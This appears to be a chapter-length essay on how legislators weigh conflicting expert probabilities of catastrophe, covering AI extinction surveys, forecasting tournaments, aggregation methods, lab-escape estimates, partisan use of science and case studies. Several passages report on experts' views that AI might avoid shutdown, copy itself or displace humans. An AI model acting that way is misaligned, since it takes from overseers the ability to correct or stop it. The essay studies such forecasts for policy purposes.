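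The 2022 tournament on extinction risk, formally the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, tried to narrow such gaps. It brought together 169 people, about half of them experts on particular risks and half of them "superforecasters", who have excellent records at predicting near-term events. For distant dates, the organisers rewarded participants for correctly predicting each other's answers. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the organisers, gives these medians:

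| Group | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| The fifth of superforecasters who best predicted others' answers | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| The fifth of AI experts who best predicted others' answers | 3% | 0.24% |

The typical AI expert put the risk of extinction at about eight times the typical superforecaster's figure. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants spent four months in discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side moved the other much. The researchers suggest that people may look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong.

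If a legislator trusted only the AI experts who best predicted other participants' forecasts, the experts' figure would fall from 3% to 0.24%, but that group, the top fifth, contained only five people. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters did well at this task mainly by predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, a small social group whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another.

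Newer results show that the gap depends on the event. The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave a 62% probability to the smaller disaster, defined as at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, according to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and the public's median was 35%. A committee that asked only about extinction could wrongly conclude that superforecasters are generally relaxed about AI.

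*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts on the panel's earlier questions came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. If the same is true of catastrophic risks, even a witness who gives an honest range leaves out much of the uncertainty that other witnesses would reveal.

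### Why the experts disagree

Some of the disagreement may come from what experts have read. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 academics, engineers and safety researchers who work on AI. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, thought catastrophic risks were overstated, and tended to believe humans could switch off a misbehaving system. The other saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

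The least concerned respondents knew the least about research on AI safety. Many, for example, did not know the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding shutdown. According to Field's abstract, only 21% of respondents had heard of it, although a table in the paper implies that 37% knew at least a little about it. The most concerned respondents, however, were slightly less familiar with the engineering of current systems.

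This doesn't show that reading about safety makes people worried, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about it. Only 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme Field was affiliated with.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a longer study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, suggests that ignorance of the other side's arguments explains only part of the gap. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical about extinction from AI and 11 who were concerned about it, and had them read, debate and make forecasts for eight weeks in 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 had gone only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and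 the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates gave a reason unrelated to the debate, which was that policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to the risk.

The two groups' forecasts were closer on some other questions. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would do severe harm to humanity within the next thousand years. They differed mainly about speed. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

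The participants also looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would show that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer was expected to narrow the gap between the groups by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. A legislator who waits for new evidence to bring the experts into agreement may therefore wait a long time.

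Forecasters' track records so far also don't show which side to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked forecasts on the 38 tournament questions whose answers were known. Across four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given the progress that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. But across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy was unrelated to how much long-term risk they predicted.

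People with very different probabilities can still want the same policy. One sceptic in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues wrote that governments should respond to a 1% chance of most of humanity dying as they would to a 25% chance. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential disasters, the tournament's superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share. That choice cost them nothing, and they might have disagreed more about a law that imposed heavy costs on industry. Still, a committee that asks witnesses only for probabilities would not learn which policies they agree on.

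### Turning five numbers into one

Suppose five witnesses give a committee probabilities of 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90% for the same catastrophe over the same period. A clerk who has to report one figure could choose any of three common summaries.

The mean is the sum divided by five, which is 116.1% ÷ 5, or 23.2%. The median is the middle figure, 5%. To find the geometric mean of odds, the clerk turns each probability p into odds by calculating p ÷ (1 − p), multiplies the five results together and takes the fifth root:

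(0.001001 × 0.010101 × 0.05263 × 0.25 × 9)^(1/5) = 0.0654

She then turns these odds back into a probability, 0.0654 ÷ 1.0654, or about 6.1%. Averaging the witnesses' log-odds and converting the average to a probability gives the same result.

The choice of summary could decide a vote. If a law costs 10 units and would prevent a loss of 100, it is worth passing when the chance of the loss is above 10%. Of the three summaries, only the mean is above 10%, so only the mean would justify passing the law.

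Each way of combining the experts' probabilities has an advantage. The mean lets the committee calculate the correct expected loss if exactly one witness is right, each is equally likely to be that witness, and the committee must act before learning which. The median protects the committee from a witness who exaggerates, because raising an estimate that is already above the median, say from 90% to 99%, doesn't change it. If a discovery leads every witness to triple her odds, the geometric mean of the odds also triples, which is generally not true of the odds implied by the mean probability.

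The geometric mean has a serious weakness when probabilities are tiny. If the most sceptical witness says one in a million instead of 0.1%, the geometric mean falls from 6.1% to 1.6%, while the arithmetic mean stays at about 23.2%. If she says zero, the geometric mean becomes zero whatever the others say. By Russell's account, a clerk who applied it to Schumer's forum would have reported zero risk.

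The tournament offers some evidence for using the median. The Forecasting Research Institute found that taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation compared with individual forecasters. But this result came from short-term questions, many about unlikely events that did not happen, so it cannot show which summary works best for a catastrophe nobody has observed.

Whoever invites the witnesses can change the result as much as whoever summarises them. Removing one of the five has these effects:

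| Witnesses | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 23.2% | 5% | 6.1% |
| Without the witness who says 90% | 6.5% | 3% | 1.9% |
| Without the witness who says 0.1% | 29% | 12.5% | 15.7% |

With the 10% threshold, all three summaries count against the law if the most alarmed witness is left out, and in favour of it if the most sceptical is left out. A chair could therefore get either result by choosing which witness to leave out, without anyone saying anything untrue.

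Real committees face similar choices. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) quotes two estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity by 2100. Forecasters on the website Metaculus put it at about 3%, and the philosopher Toby Ord at about 10%. Inviting the Harvard audience that answered a similar question would have raised the figure to about 50%. A committee could limit this problem by publishing every witness's answer, along with the event and period it refers to, and by explaining how it chose the witnesses.

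### Bird flu and laboratory escapes

Experts on pandemics have disagreed just as sharply. De Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 19 medical experts and 17 experts in related fields at a meeting about pandemic influenza. The median medical expert gave about a 15% chance that H5N1 bird flu would begin to spread efficiently between people within three years. The experts in related fields generally thought it much more likely.

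The virus did not begin to spread that way, which makes the medical experts' answer look better, though one outcome proves little. But they also saw almost no chance that adequate vaccines or antiviral drugs would be available if the virus did start to spread. A legislator who heard only their 15% estimate would have missed the advice she could act on.

A later dispute concerned what is often called gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) argued that even a moderate programme of such experiments would put many lives at substantial risk. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby then estimated that each laboratory doing this work had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per year of starting a pandemic that would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people.

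The virologist Ron Fouchier, who had done such experiments, started from the same data but concluded that a laboratory accident would cause a pandemic once every 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply one every 1,000 to 10,000 years of a laboratory's work, so the estimates differ by a factor of at least 3 million. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis that quotes both estimates, attributes the difference to the special precautions that Fouchier said he had taken.

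Precautions can produce such a large gap if they fail independently. Three independent safeguards that each fail one time in a hundred would cut the risk by a factor of a million. They would cut it by far less if one careless worker could defeat all three. The Reactor Safety Study had the same problem with shared causes of failure. A legislator could therefore learn more by asking both sides how the safeguards might fail together than by asking either side for a more exact probability.

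Averaging the estimates would not have helped. The arithmetic mean of Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure and Fouchier's is one pandemic in about 20,000 years, while the geometric mean of the odds is one in about 18 million years. Fouchier's estimate has almost no effect on the arithmetic mean beyond halving the risk, and neither average matches what anyone in the dispute believed.

*Gain-of-Function Research* gives Lipsitch and Inglesby's range of expected deaths as 2,000 to 1.4 million per laboratory per year. The lower end multiplies 2 million deaths by the higher probability, 0.1%. With the lower probability, 0.01%, it would be 200.

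The White House, not Congress, made the main decision when it paused funding for some of this research in October 2014. Lipsitch and Inglesby published their figures two months later, so the figures can't have caused the pause. Nobody appears to have documented a member of Congress relying on either side's estimate.

The National Institutes of Health then hired Ritterson and Casagrande's firm, Gryphon Scientific, for an independent assessment of the risks and benefits, according to *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017). *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that the firm put the annual chance of a pandemic from an accident in such research in the United States at 0.002% to 0.1%. This is closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate than to Fouchier's, although it covers a whole country's research instead of one laboratory's. The highest figure in the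 range is still 50 times the lowest. Rocco Casagrande, the firm's executive chairman, was later one of the 17 people whom Schumer asked for a p(doom).

### How listeners simplify the conflict

Decision-makers seldom average the probabilities experts give them. In the spring of 2011, US President Barack Obama had to decide whether to send soldiers to a compound in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might be living. The journalist Mark Bowden writes in *The Finish* that the CIA officer leading the search put the chance that he was there at 95%, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60%. Others said about 80%, and a few said 40% or less. Obama told his advisers, "This is fifty-fifty."

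Obama put the odds of finding bin Laden at "fifty-fifty" before ordering the raid, which found him. None of the usual ways of combining the estimates of 95%, 80%, 60% and 40% gives 50%. The mean is 69%, the median is 70% and the geometric mean of odds gives 75%. Obama may have meant that he didn't know. He may also have been testing the plan against pessimistic odds. If the raid was worth ordering at 50%, he didn't need to find out whether the true figure was 60% or 95%.

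The same shortcut would be much less accurate for a rare catastrophe. If a legislator heard 0.38% from superforecasters and 3% from AI experts and decided that it was a coin toss, her figure would be more than 16 times the larger estimate. She might just as easily decide that the experts don't know and treat the risk as zero. Obama was also an elected politician, but he was choosing a single operation and could question his advisers for weeks, while a legislator is one vote among many and may hear each expert for five minutes.

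A parliamentary committee can also respond to contradictory evidence by giving its own probability in words. In February 2024 the Communications and Digital Committee of the UK House of Lords published *Large language models and generative AI*, after taking evidence from people who disagreed about existential risk. It concluded that such risks would almost certainly not appear within three years and were "highly likely" not to appear within the next decade. It told the government to keep watching for them, but not to let them distract from AI's opportunities and more immediate dangers. Members of the Lords vote on bills but don't face election, so their incentives differ from those of elected legislators.

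On the yardstick that British intelligence analysts use, "highly likely" means 80–90%. Read that way, the committee's sentence left a 10–20% chance that existential risks would appear within ten years, which is more than the median AI researcher gave for all time. The committee probably meant a much lower chance, and its wording sounds reassuring, but someone else could quote the same sentence as an official warning.

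Staff preparing a briefing can now ask a chatbot to do the summarising. In November 2026, Kauk put the first question from the 2023 survey to 241 large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% among the human researchers. An aide who checked the answer with five different models could easily believe there was a consensus.

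The 241 answers are far from independent, because the models learn from much of the same text, including published surveys of experts. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Models released after early March 2026 differ less from one another than older ones do. The typical answer also varied with price, from about 7% among the cheapest models to 13% among the most expensive. Kauk did not study the people who use the models, so it is unknown how often such figures reach legislators. An aide who wants to know what researchers think should ask for the spread of their answers and check it against the original survey, because a model's own estimate leaves out most of the disagreement.

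## Party, interest and trust in the source

An expert's probability can shape a law only if a legislator comes across it, believes it and sees some advantage in repeating it. Party and money can interfere at each step. A legislator may never see a figure because her party's staff and witnesses draw on different research from the other side's. She may see it but misread it because she dislikes what it implies. Or she may believe it but stay silent because repeating it would hurt her voters or donors.

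### Which research each party cites

*Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) traced the research that enters the record of the US Congress. The study examined 49,345 committee reports and hearing documents, and 191,118 publications from 121 think tanks that lean clearly left or right. These documents contained 424,199 references to scientific papers.

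Documents from committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite research as those from committees under Republican control. Left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite research as right-leaning ones. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it cited research 196 more times, on average, in the following two-year Congress. This comparison helps separate the effect of party control from differences between committees.

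Citing less research does not necessarily mean using less evidence. Republicans might rely more on industry or government agencies, for example, but a preliminary check of hearing witnesses found no evidence that they relied more on people from outside universities and research organisations. American scientists are also mostly Democrats, and may study questions that interest Democrats more than Republicans.

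The parties also cite different papers. Only 5–6% of the cited papers appeared in documents from both sides. Most papers were cited only once, so both sides could not have cited them, but the gap remains when those papers are excluded. Among papers that congressional committees cited at least twice, 31.1% had citations from both sides, compared with the 58.7% that Furnas and colleagues would expect if party made no difference. Two think-tank papers on the minimum wage, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, cited 62 studies between them and had only one in common. The left-leaning paper cited research on how higher wages affect the distribution of income, while the right-leaning one cited research on job losses.

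If the same happened with AI, one party could read surveys about extinction while the other read estimates of what regulation would cost, without either misreading its sources. The risk may be greatest for subjects that already divide the parties. According to Northwestern University's *Bipartisan-cited science is powerful but rare*, a follow-up by the same research group found that papers cited by both sides were concentrated in areas such as economics and health care, and absent from climate governance.

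These counts measure what entered the record, whether or not members read it. Hearing documents include witnesses' prepared statements, so a citation may come from a professor whom the chair invited but the other committee members did not listen to.

Furnas and colleagues also surveyed about 3,500 people who work in or around government, such as congressional staff, civil servants, lobbyists and judges. Most do not hold elected office, but some decide which figures a legislator sees. Among Democrats, 96% at least partly trusted scientists to "create knowledge that is unbiased and accurate", compared with 63.7% of Republicans. The gap was wider for complete trust, at 44.1% against 9.9%. An endorsement from a scientific body would probably also increase trust in a probability more among Democrats than among Republicans, since 61.2% of the Democrats called the National Academies of Sciences,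 Engineering, and Medicine very trustworthy on public policy, compared with 22.8% of the Republicans.

### How politicians read unwelcome numbers

Legislators can reject a number without distrusting its source if they engage in motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether it suits their existing views or interests. Some of the best evidence that elected politicians do this comes from Denmark.

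In November 2014, researchers invited all 2,445 of Denmark's city councillors to take a survey, and 954 did. Danish councillors resemble legislators in that they win elections, mostly as members of national parties, and decide how to run schools and care for the elderly, although few do the job full-time.

Some councillors saw a table of invented figures on how many parents were satisfied with each of two schools. The table gave only the numbers of parents, so councillors had to work out the percentages, which were 84% for one school and 75% for the other. Others did the same for two road-maintenance suppliers. When the suppliers' labels were A and B, about three-quarters of councillors picked the better one, whatever their politics. When the labels were "public" and "private", 84–98% of councillors answered correctly if the result suited their views on privatisation, but only 38–61% did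 if it most contradicted their views.

In another test, the councillors compared a public and a private provider of rehabilitation after injuries, using one, three or five sets of figures that all favored the same provider. When the private provider did better, the gap between councillors who welcomed the result and those who disliked it grew from 28 percentage points with one set to 50 with five, because the extra figures mainly helped councillors who already liked the result. The trend was less certain when the public provider did better, but a witness still should not expect a longer list of numbers to do much to persuade a doubtful member.

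A related experiment with 889 councillors tested a remedy that had worked on other people, which was to ask them to justify their answers to someone who disagreed. The task was again to pick the better of two suppliers, this time of care for the elderly:

| Group | Correct when the result was least welcome | Correct when it was most welcome | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillors, no justification | 57% | 92% | 35 points |
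| Councillors, justification required | 44% | 98% | 54 points |
| Public, no justification | 32% | 83% | 51 points |
| Public, justification required | 47% | 81% | 34 points |

Having to justify themselves seemed to make the public less biased, though that evidence is weak, and it made the politicians more biased. In a separate test, councillors who had to justify themselves spent 21% longer looking at the information, so laziness is an unlikely explanation. The effect came from councillors who had served for at least five years, while those elected the year before showed none. The researchers suggest that politicians learn on the job to defend a position and avoid looking inconsistent.

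A public hearing also requires members to defend their views in front of opponents. If national legislators behave like the experienced councillors, they may judge an unwelcome probability more fairly in a private briefing. However, the experiments used quick, hypothetical questions with nothing at stake. Some councillors may also have drawn on what they already knew about private suppliers, which would be sensible in real life, although the instructions told them to use only the table.

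#### Aid officials

Appointed officials make similar mistakes, although their jobs require them to be impartial. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, surveyed 2,878 staff of the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development. Each person saw a table like this one:

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Took the action | 223 | 75 |
| Did not take the action | 107 | 21 |

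People who did not take the action did better, at 107 out of 128 (84%), than people who did, at 223 out of 298 (75%). The action appears to work because the largest number is in the first cell. In other versions, the researchers swapped the column headings, which reversed the conclusion.

When the table was about a skin cream, 65% of staff interpreted it correctly. When the same numbers described how minimum wages affect the incomes of the poor, only 45% did, which is worse than guessing. Ideology explains part of the drop. Staff who most strongly preferred equality were 6.3 percentage points less likely than neutral colleagues to answer correctly when the data showed that minimum wages hurt the poor. Those who most strongly preferred unequal incomes were 7.2 points less likely to answer correctly when the data showed the opposite. These effects are much smaller than the 20-point drop, part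 of which may have occurred because the minimum-wage scenario was more complicated.

Banuri and colleagues later gave the problem to 81 of the UK department's economists, first alone and then in pairs. Accuracy rose by 12% after the pairs discussed it, but the economists had already seen the problem that morning, so practice could account for the gain.

### Findings that both parties accept

Other experiments are more hopeful. In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, Lee (2021) presented expert conclusions to American local and state policymakers. Some learned that needle exchanges do not increase drug use, which suits Democrats better, some that rent control does not make more housing affordable, which suits Republicans better, and others that genetically modified food is safe to eat. The policymakers' views moved towards the experts' whether or not the conclusion suited their party.

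The sample of 690 included elected officials, appointed officials and state legislators' staff, but leaving out the staff barely changed the results. Policy support shifted by only 4% to 9% of the length of the scale, and the smallest shift could be due to chance. In an appendix, Lee cautions that the experiment cannot rule out motivated reasoning. Many people in the party that already agreed with the experts had little room to move further. When Lee counted only whether people sided with the experts, the message on rent control moved Republicans by 21 percentage points and Democrats by 5. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues, in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, found the published results almost perfectly reproducible, which makes errors in the analysis unlikely but does not rule out motivated reasoning.

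A newer experiment, described in Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, varied the quality of the evidence given to 232 elected local officials in the United States, including mayors and council members. The officials read about policies such as rent control and stand-your-ground laws. Evidence from several large studies raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, while a single small study or an anecdote had little effect.

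The Danish and American results may differ because Lee's American participants read a plain conclusion, whereas the Danish councillors had to interpret a table, which gave them more room to reach the answer they preferred. Unlike the persuasive American messages, a lone expert's p(doom) is not supported by a set of large studies and is contradicted by other experts, so a legislator who dislikes the figure can easily find an expert who agrees with her.

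Knowledge alone would not close the gap between parties either. In *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized*, Lee, Nyhan and colleagues (2021) compared American government officials with the public and found that the officials were better informed about the facts but just as divided by party.

### Good news and bad news about the climate

New forecasts can divide people further if each side accepts only the ones it likes. In *How People Update Beliefs about Climate Change*, Sunstein, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues (2016) found signs of this among members of the American public, none of whom were legislators.

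The researchers recruited 302 volunteers online and sorted them by how strongly they believed in man-made climate change and favoured action on it. Participants first read that many scientists expected warming of up to 6°F, then gave their own estimates. Next, half were told to assume that scientists had revised their forecast down to 1–5°F, and half that scientists had revised it up to 7–11°F. Sunstein (2018), in *How do People Really Think about Climate Change?*, reports how far each group moved, and adds a rerun in which nobody saw the 6°F figure first:

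| Belief in man-made climate change | Change after good news | Change after bad news | Good news, rerun | Bad news, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | about 1°F | about 0 | 1.85°F | 1.4°F |
| Moderate | about 1.5°F | about 1.5°F | 1.6°F | 1.8°F |
| Strong | 0.9°F | nearly 2°F | 1.4°F | 2.3°F |

Weak believers responded more to good news than to bad, and strong believers did the reverse. But the most striking result, that weak believers did not respond to bad news, did not recur in the rerun.

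People's starting estimates may also explain part of the pattern. In the rerun, strong believers began at an average of 5.3°F. If the news was the same as before, the good forecast centred on 3°F, 2.3 degrees away, and the bad one on 9°F, 3.7 degrees away. They would then have moved about 0.6 of the distance towards each, giving both forecasts the same weight. In the first experiment they began at 6.3°F and moved roughly 0.3 of the distance towards the good news and 0.7 towards the bad, so their response was asymmetric whether measured in degrees or as a share of the distance. Sunstein notes that even this might not require motivated reasoning, because people whose priors lean to one side can respond unequally to good and bad news while following Bayes' rule.

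If legislators do react this way, a committee that hears one expert say 1% and another say 20% could end up more divided than before. Members would lean towards whichever forecast was convenient, much as people lean towards the convenient end of an unexplained range.

Doubters can change their views, however. Tohidi, Balietti and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, randomly gave most of a group of 1,000 American climate sceptics a news article about climate change and the rest an unrelated one. Those who read about climate change became more concerned, by a little over 0.2 standard deviations, although other sceptics had predicted that such articles would backfire. Overall, they did not become more willing to support climate policies, though the milder sceptics among them did. A legislator could likewise come to believe an expert's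 figure and still vote as before, especially if acting on it would be expensive for the people who elected her.

### North Carolina's sea-level law

In March 2010, scientists advising North Carolina's Coastal Resources Commission, which regulates building along the shore, estimated that the sea would rise by about 0.4 to 1.4 metres by 2100. They recommended that the state plan for one metre. This was an expert forecast of a distant danger that nobody could yet check, although it gave no probability.

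The projected rise in sea level alarmed property owners in North Carolina, because land could become harder to build on, insure or sell if the state adopted the figure. NC-20, a group named after the state's 20 coastal counties, argued that the scientists had no good evidence that the rise would accelerate. An early draft of the resulting bill would have required the state to calculate future rises by extending the trend since 1900 in a straight line, which would have ruled out any acceleration. The draft was ridiculed nationally, and the state House of Representatives refused to accept it.

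The law that passed in 2012, House Bill 819, was milder, but it still stopped the state from acting on a forecast of sea-level rise for four years. It forbade the commission to define a rate of rise for regulatory purposes before July 2016, and barred other state agencies from setting one at all. It also ordered the scientists to update their report by the end of March 2015 and to review research on every possibility, including a fall in sea level. The commission had to study the costs and benefits of regulating. Counties and towns could still set their own rates. Scientists could still publish whatever they liked, although some headlines suggested that the state had banned climate science.

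The commission then asked for an update covering only the next 30 years. The scientists' 2015 report gave separate ranges for five places along the coast. Its central estimates of sea-level rise by 2045 ran from about 6 centimetres at Wilmington, if past trends continued, to about 21 centimetres at Duck, if greenhouse gas emissions were high.

These figures look far less frightening than one metre, but the two reports are consistent. If the rise grows with the square of time and reaches one metre after 90 years, then after 30 years, a third of the time, it would reach only a ninth of a metre, or 11 centimetres. By shortening the period, the commission left out most of the projected rise without asking the scientists to change their minds. The shorter period was also defensible, since 30 years is the length of a typical mortgage and forecasts for it are more certain.

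Party politics and property interests both contributed to the law. Republicans had won control of both chambers in 2010, and their majority gave the bill's supporters the votes to pass it. The House passed the final version by 68 to 46. The Democratic governor, Beverly Perdue, neither signed nor vetoed it, so it became law.

Property interests explain better than party why the legislature took up this forecast and how it responded. The sponsor, Pat McElraft, was a Republican who represented a coastal district and had worked as an estate agent. The law restricted only the use of the forecast that threatened coastal development, and did not restrict climate research. Party hostility to climate science probably made the ban easier to pass, but would not by itself have produced such a narrow ban. Nobody can tell from the votes which members doubted the forecast and which believed it but feared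 the consequences.

The fight also began when a number was about to affect what people could build. Experts' estimates of the risk from AI have mostly had no such consequences, so legislators' calm response to them so far is weak evidence of how they would react to an estimate that triggered a costly rule.

### Does AI risk have a partisan pattern?

People who work on AI policy sometimes say that the issue has no partisan pattern. Votes and statements in Congress partly support this. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a measure that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years. That September, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers to submit the most advanced systems to government testing for dangers including loss of control. Eli Crane, who raised the danger at the House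 roundtable, is also a Republican. Bernie Sanders's private Senate briefing was bipartisan.

The Senate vote is weaker evidence than its margin suggests. Senators had many reasons to oppose the measure, including child safety, musicians' rights and the powers of the states, and none of these requires believing that AI could cause extinction. The House had passed the same budget bill in May with the measure still in it and no Democratic votes, but that vote was far more about taxes and spending than about AI.

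A party difference is easier to see outside Congress. President Donald Trump revoked his Democratic predecessor's main executive order on AI in January 2025, and in December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Republican legislators who favour regulation therefore risk conflict with their own president, while those who oppose it have his support.

In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that, among the public, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. This concern can be about jobs or privacy, and it does not show what either party's legislators think about catastrophe.

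No published survey appears to have asked sitting legislators for their probability of an AI catastrophe and compared the parties. The evidence indicates that concern about AI in Congress follows party lines less closely than concern about climate change does. That could change if one party's leaders take up the issue, or if a law gives an industry reason to contest the estimates, as coastal landowners did.

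### Warnings from inside the companies

Some of the best-known estimates of AI risk come from people who build AI, which gives legislators of either party a reason to doubt those estimates. A company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which may attract investors and customers. The company may also want rules that only large firms can afford to follow. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

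The usual reply is that people deserve more credit when they speak against their own interest. American courts apply a similar idea to second-hand statements, which they generally exclude. They can make an exception if the speaker is unavailable and the statement was so damaging to her that a reasonable person would have made it only if she believed it was true.

Bayes' rule shows why this makes sense. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a witness sincerely considers AI a grave danger. If the witness's company profits from alarm, he might warn the committee 90% of the time if he is sincere and 60% of the time if he isn't. His warning multiplies the odds by 90/60, or 1.5, and raises the senator's probability to 27%. Now suppose a warning would cost him his shares. He might then warn the committee 50% of the time if he is sincere and 5% of the time if he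 isn't. The same warning now multiplies the odds by 10 and raises her probability from 20% to 71%.

Company insiders can fall into either group. An employee who holds shares may gain if warnings make the technology look valuable, and lose if they lead to strict regulation. There is more reason to believe her if she gives something up. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the risks. Daniel Kokotajlo, who put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%, left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares back.

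Such sacrifices are evidence that people are sincere, not that their probabilities are accurate. Kokotajlo's 70% and a much lower figure from an equally honest colleague cannot both be right. Former insiders can also acquire new interests, such as a book to sell or an organisation that depends on donors who fear AI.

Legislators should also be suspicious of reassuring estimates. According to Stuart Russell, people with a financial interest in AI gave estimates of zero at Schumer's forum. A senator who discounts an executive's 20% as marketing has at least as much reason to discount an executive's zero, because the company would avoid regulation if legislators believed AI was safe.

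Sunstein suggests that "surprising validators", people an audience would expect to take the other side, may reduce polarisation. An AI executive who asks for costly limits on his own company might persuade a business-friendly legislator more than an environmental campaigner could. Similarly, a safety researcher who thinks the danger is exaggerated might persuade a worried legislator. A committee could make such witnesses easier to recognise by asking everyone who gives a probability what they own, who pays them, and whether they held the same view before they had a stake in it.

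## Scenarios and worst cases given without a probability

An expert who doesn't want to defend a percentage can instead describe how a disaster would unfold. Such a description, called a scenario, usually comes without a probability. *Scenario forecasting*, a page from an OTexts textbook, explains that a forecaster usually looks for a likely outcome, whereas a scenario may be improbable and still worth preparing for.

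### What a scenario adds and hides

Suppose a witness tells a committee that there is a 2% chance of an engineered pandemic within ten years. Members learn how likely he thinks the disaster is, but not what they could do about it. A second witness describes a man who orders DNA from a company that doesn't check its customers, a virus that spreads for five weeks before any hospital tests for it, and factories that need six months to produce a vaccine. Her account gives members causes, a timetable and several points at which they could intervene by law, but they can't tell from it whether the danger justifies spending $1 million or $10 billion.

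Each added detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly as described. If a scenario has ten steps, and each is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is only about 11%. A listener who finds every step plausible may think the whole scenario is likely, a mistake like the one many Dutch councillors made about the feminist bank employee.

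A legislator can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a risk because one scenario is implausible. A disaster can happen in many ways, so it is more likely than any single scenario for it. If she rejects the second witness's account because hospitals would test sooner, she still knows little about the overall risk.

Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who studied how people respond to good and bad climate news, uses the term "probability neglect" for reacting to how bad an outcome is while largely ignoring how likely it is. He argues that this happens most when the outcome provokes strong emotion. An experiment that Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee published in 2001 shows the pattern. They asked students what they would pay to avoid a loss of $20 or a painful electric shock:

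| | Typical payment to avoid a 1% chance | Typical payment to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Painful electric shock | $7 | $10 |

Raising the probability from 1% to 99% made the students willing to pay 18 times as much to avoid losing money, but less than one and a half times as much to avoid the shock.

Students worrying about a shock are in a very different situation from legislators considering a bill. But even a legislator who understands probability perfectly well can act as if it didn't matter, if she expects voters to blame her for a disaster no matter how unlikely it looked beforehand.

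### Swine flu in 1976

*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) uses official files and interviews to reconstruct the government's response to a swine flu outbreak in January 1976 at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Thirteen soldiers fell ill and one died. Blood tests suggested that up to 500 had caught the virus, but nobody could find it spreading between people anywhere else. Scientists were alarmed because it was related to the virus they blamed for the 1918 pandemic, and because few people under 50 would have any protection.

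On 10 March, a committee of outside experts met to advise the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC). Most privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%, though the flu researcher Edwin Kilbourne thought one very likely. They didn't discuss these figures, which they regarded as personal judgements, not science. Few expected the virus to be as severe as the 1918 virus, and antibiotics would now save many patients.

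The committee agreed that manufacturers should produce a vaccine and that officials should plan how to give it to people. It did not settle whether vaccination should go ahead if no more cases appeared. One member, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would make the government store the vaccine instead. According to a reporter who was there, nobody answered him.

Over the next few weeks, officials described the danger in very different terms:

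| Source | How likely | How severe |
|---|---|---|
| Committee members, privately, 10 March | Mostly 2–20% | Probably milder than 1918 |
| CDC director's memo, 13 March | "Strong possibility" | Virus related to that of 1918 |
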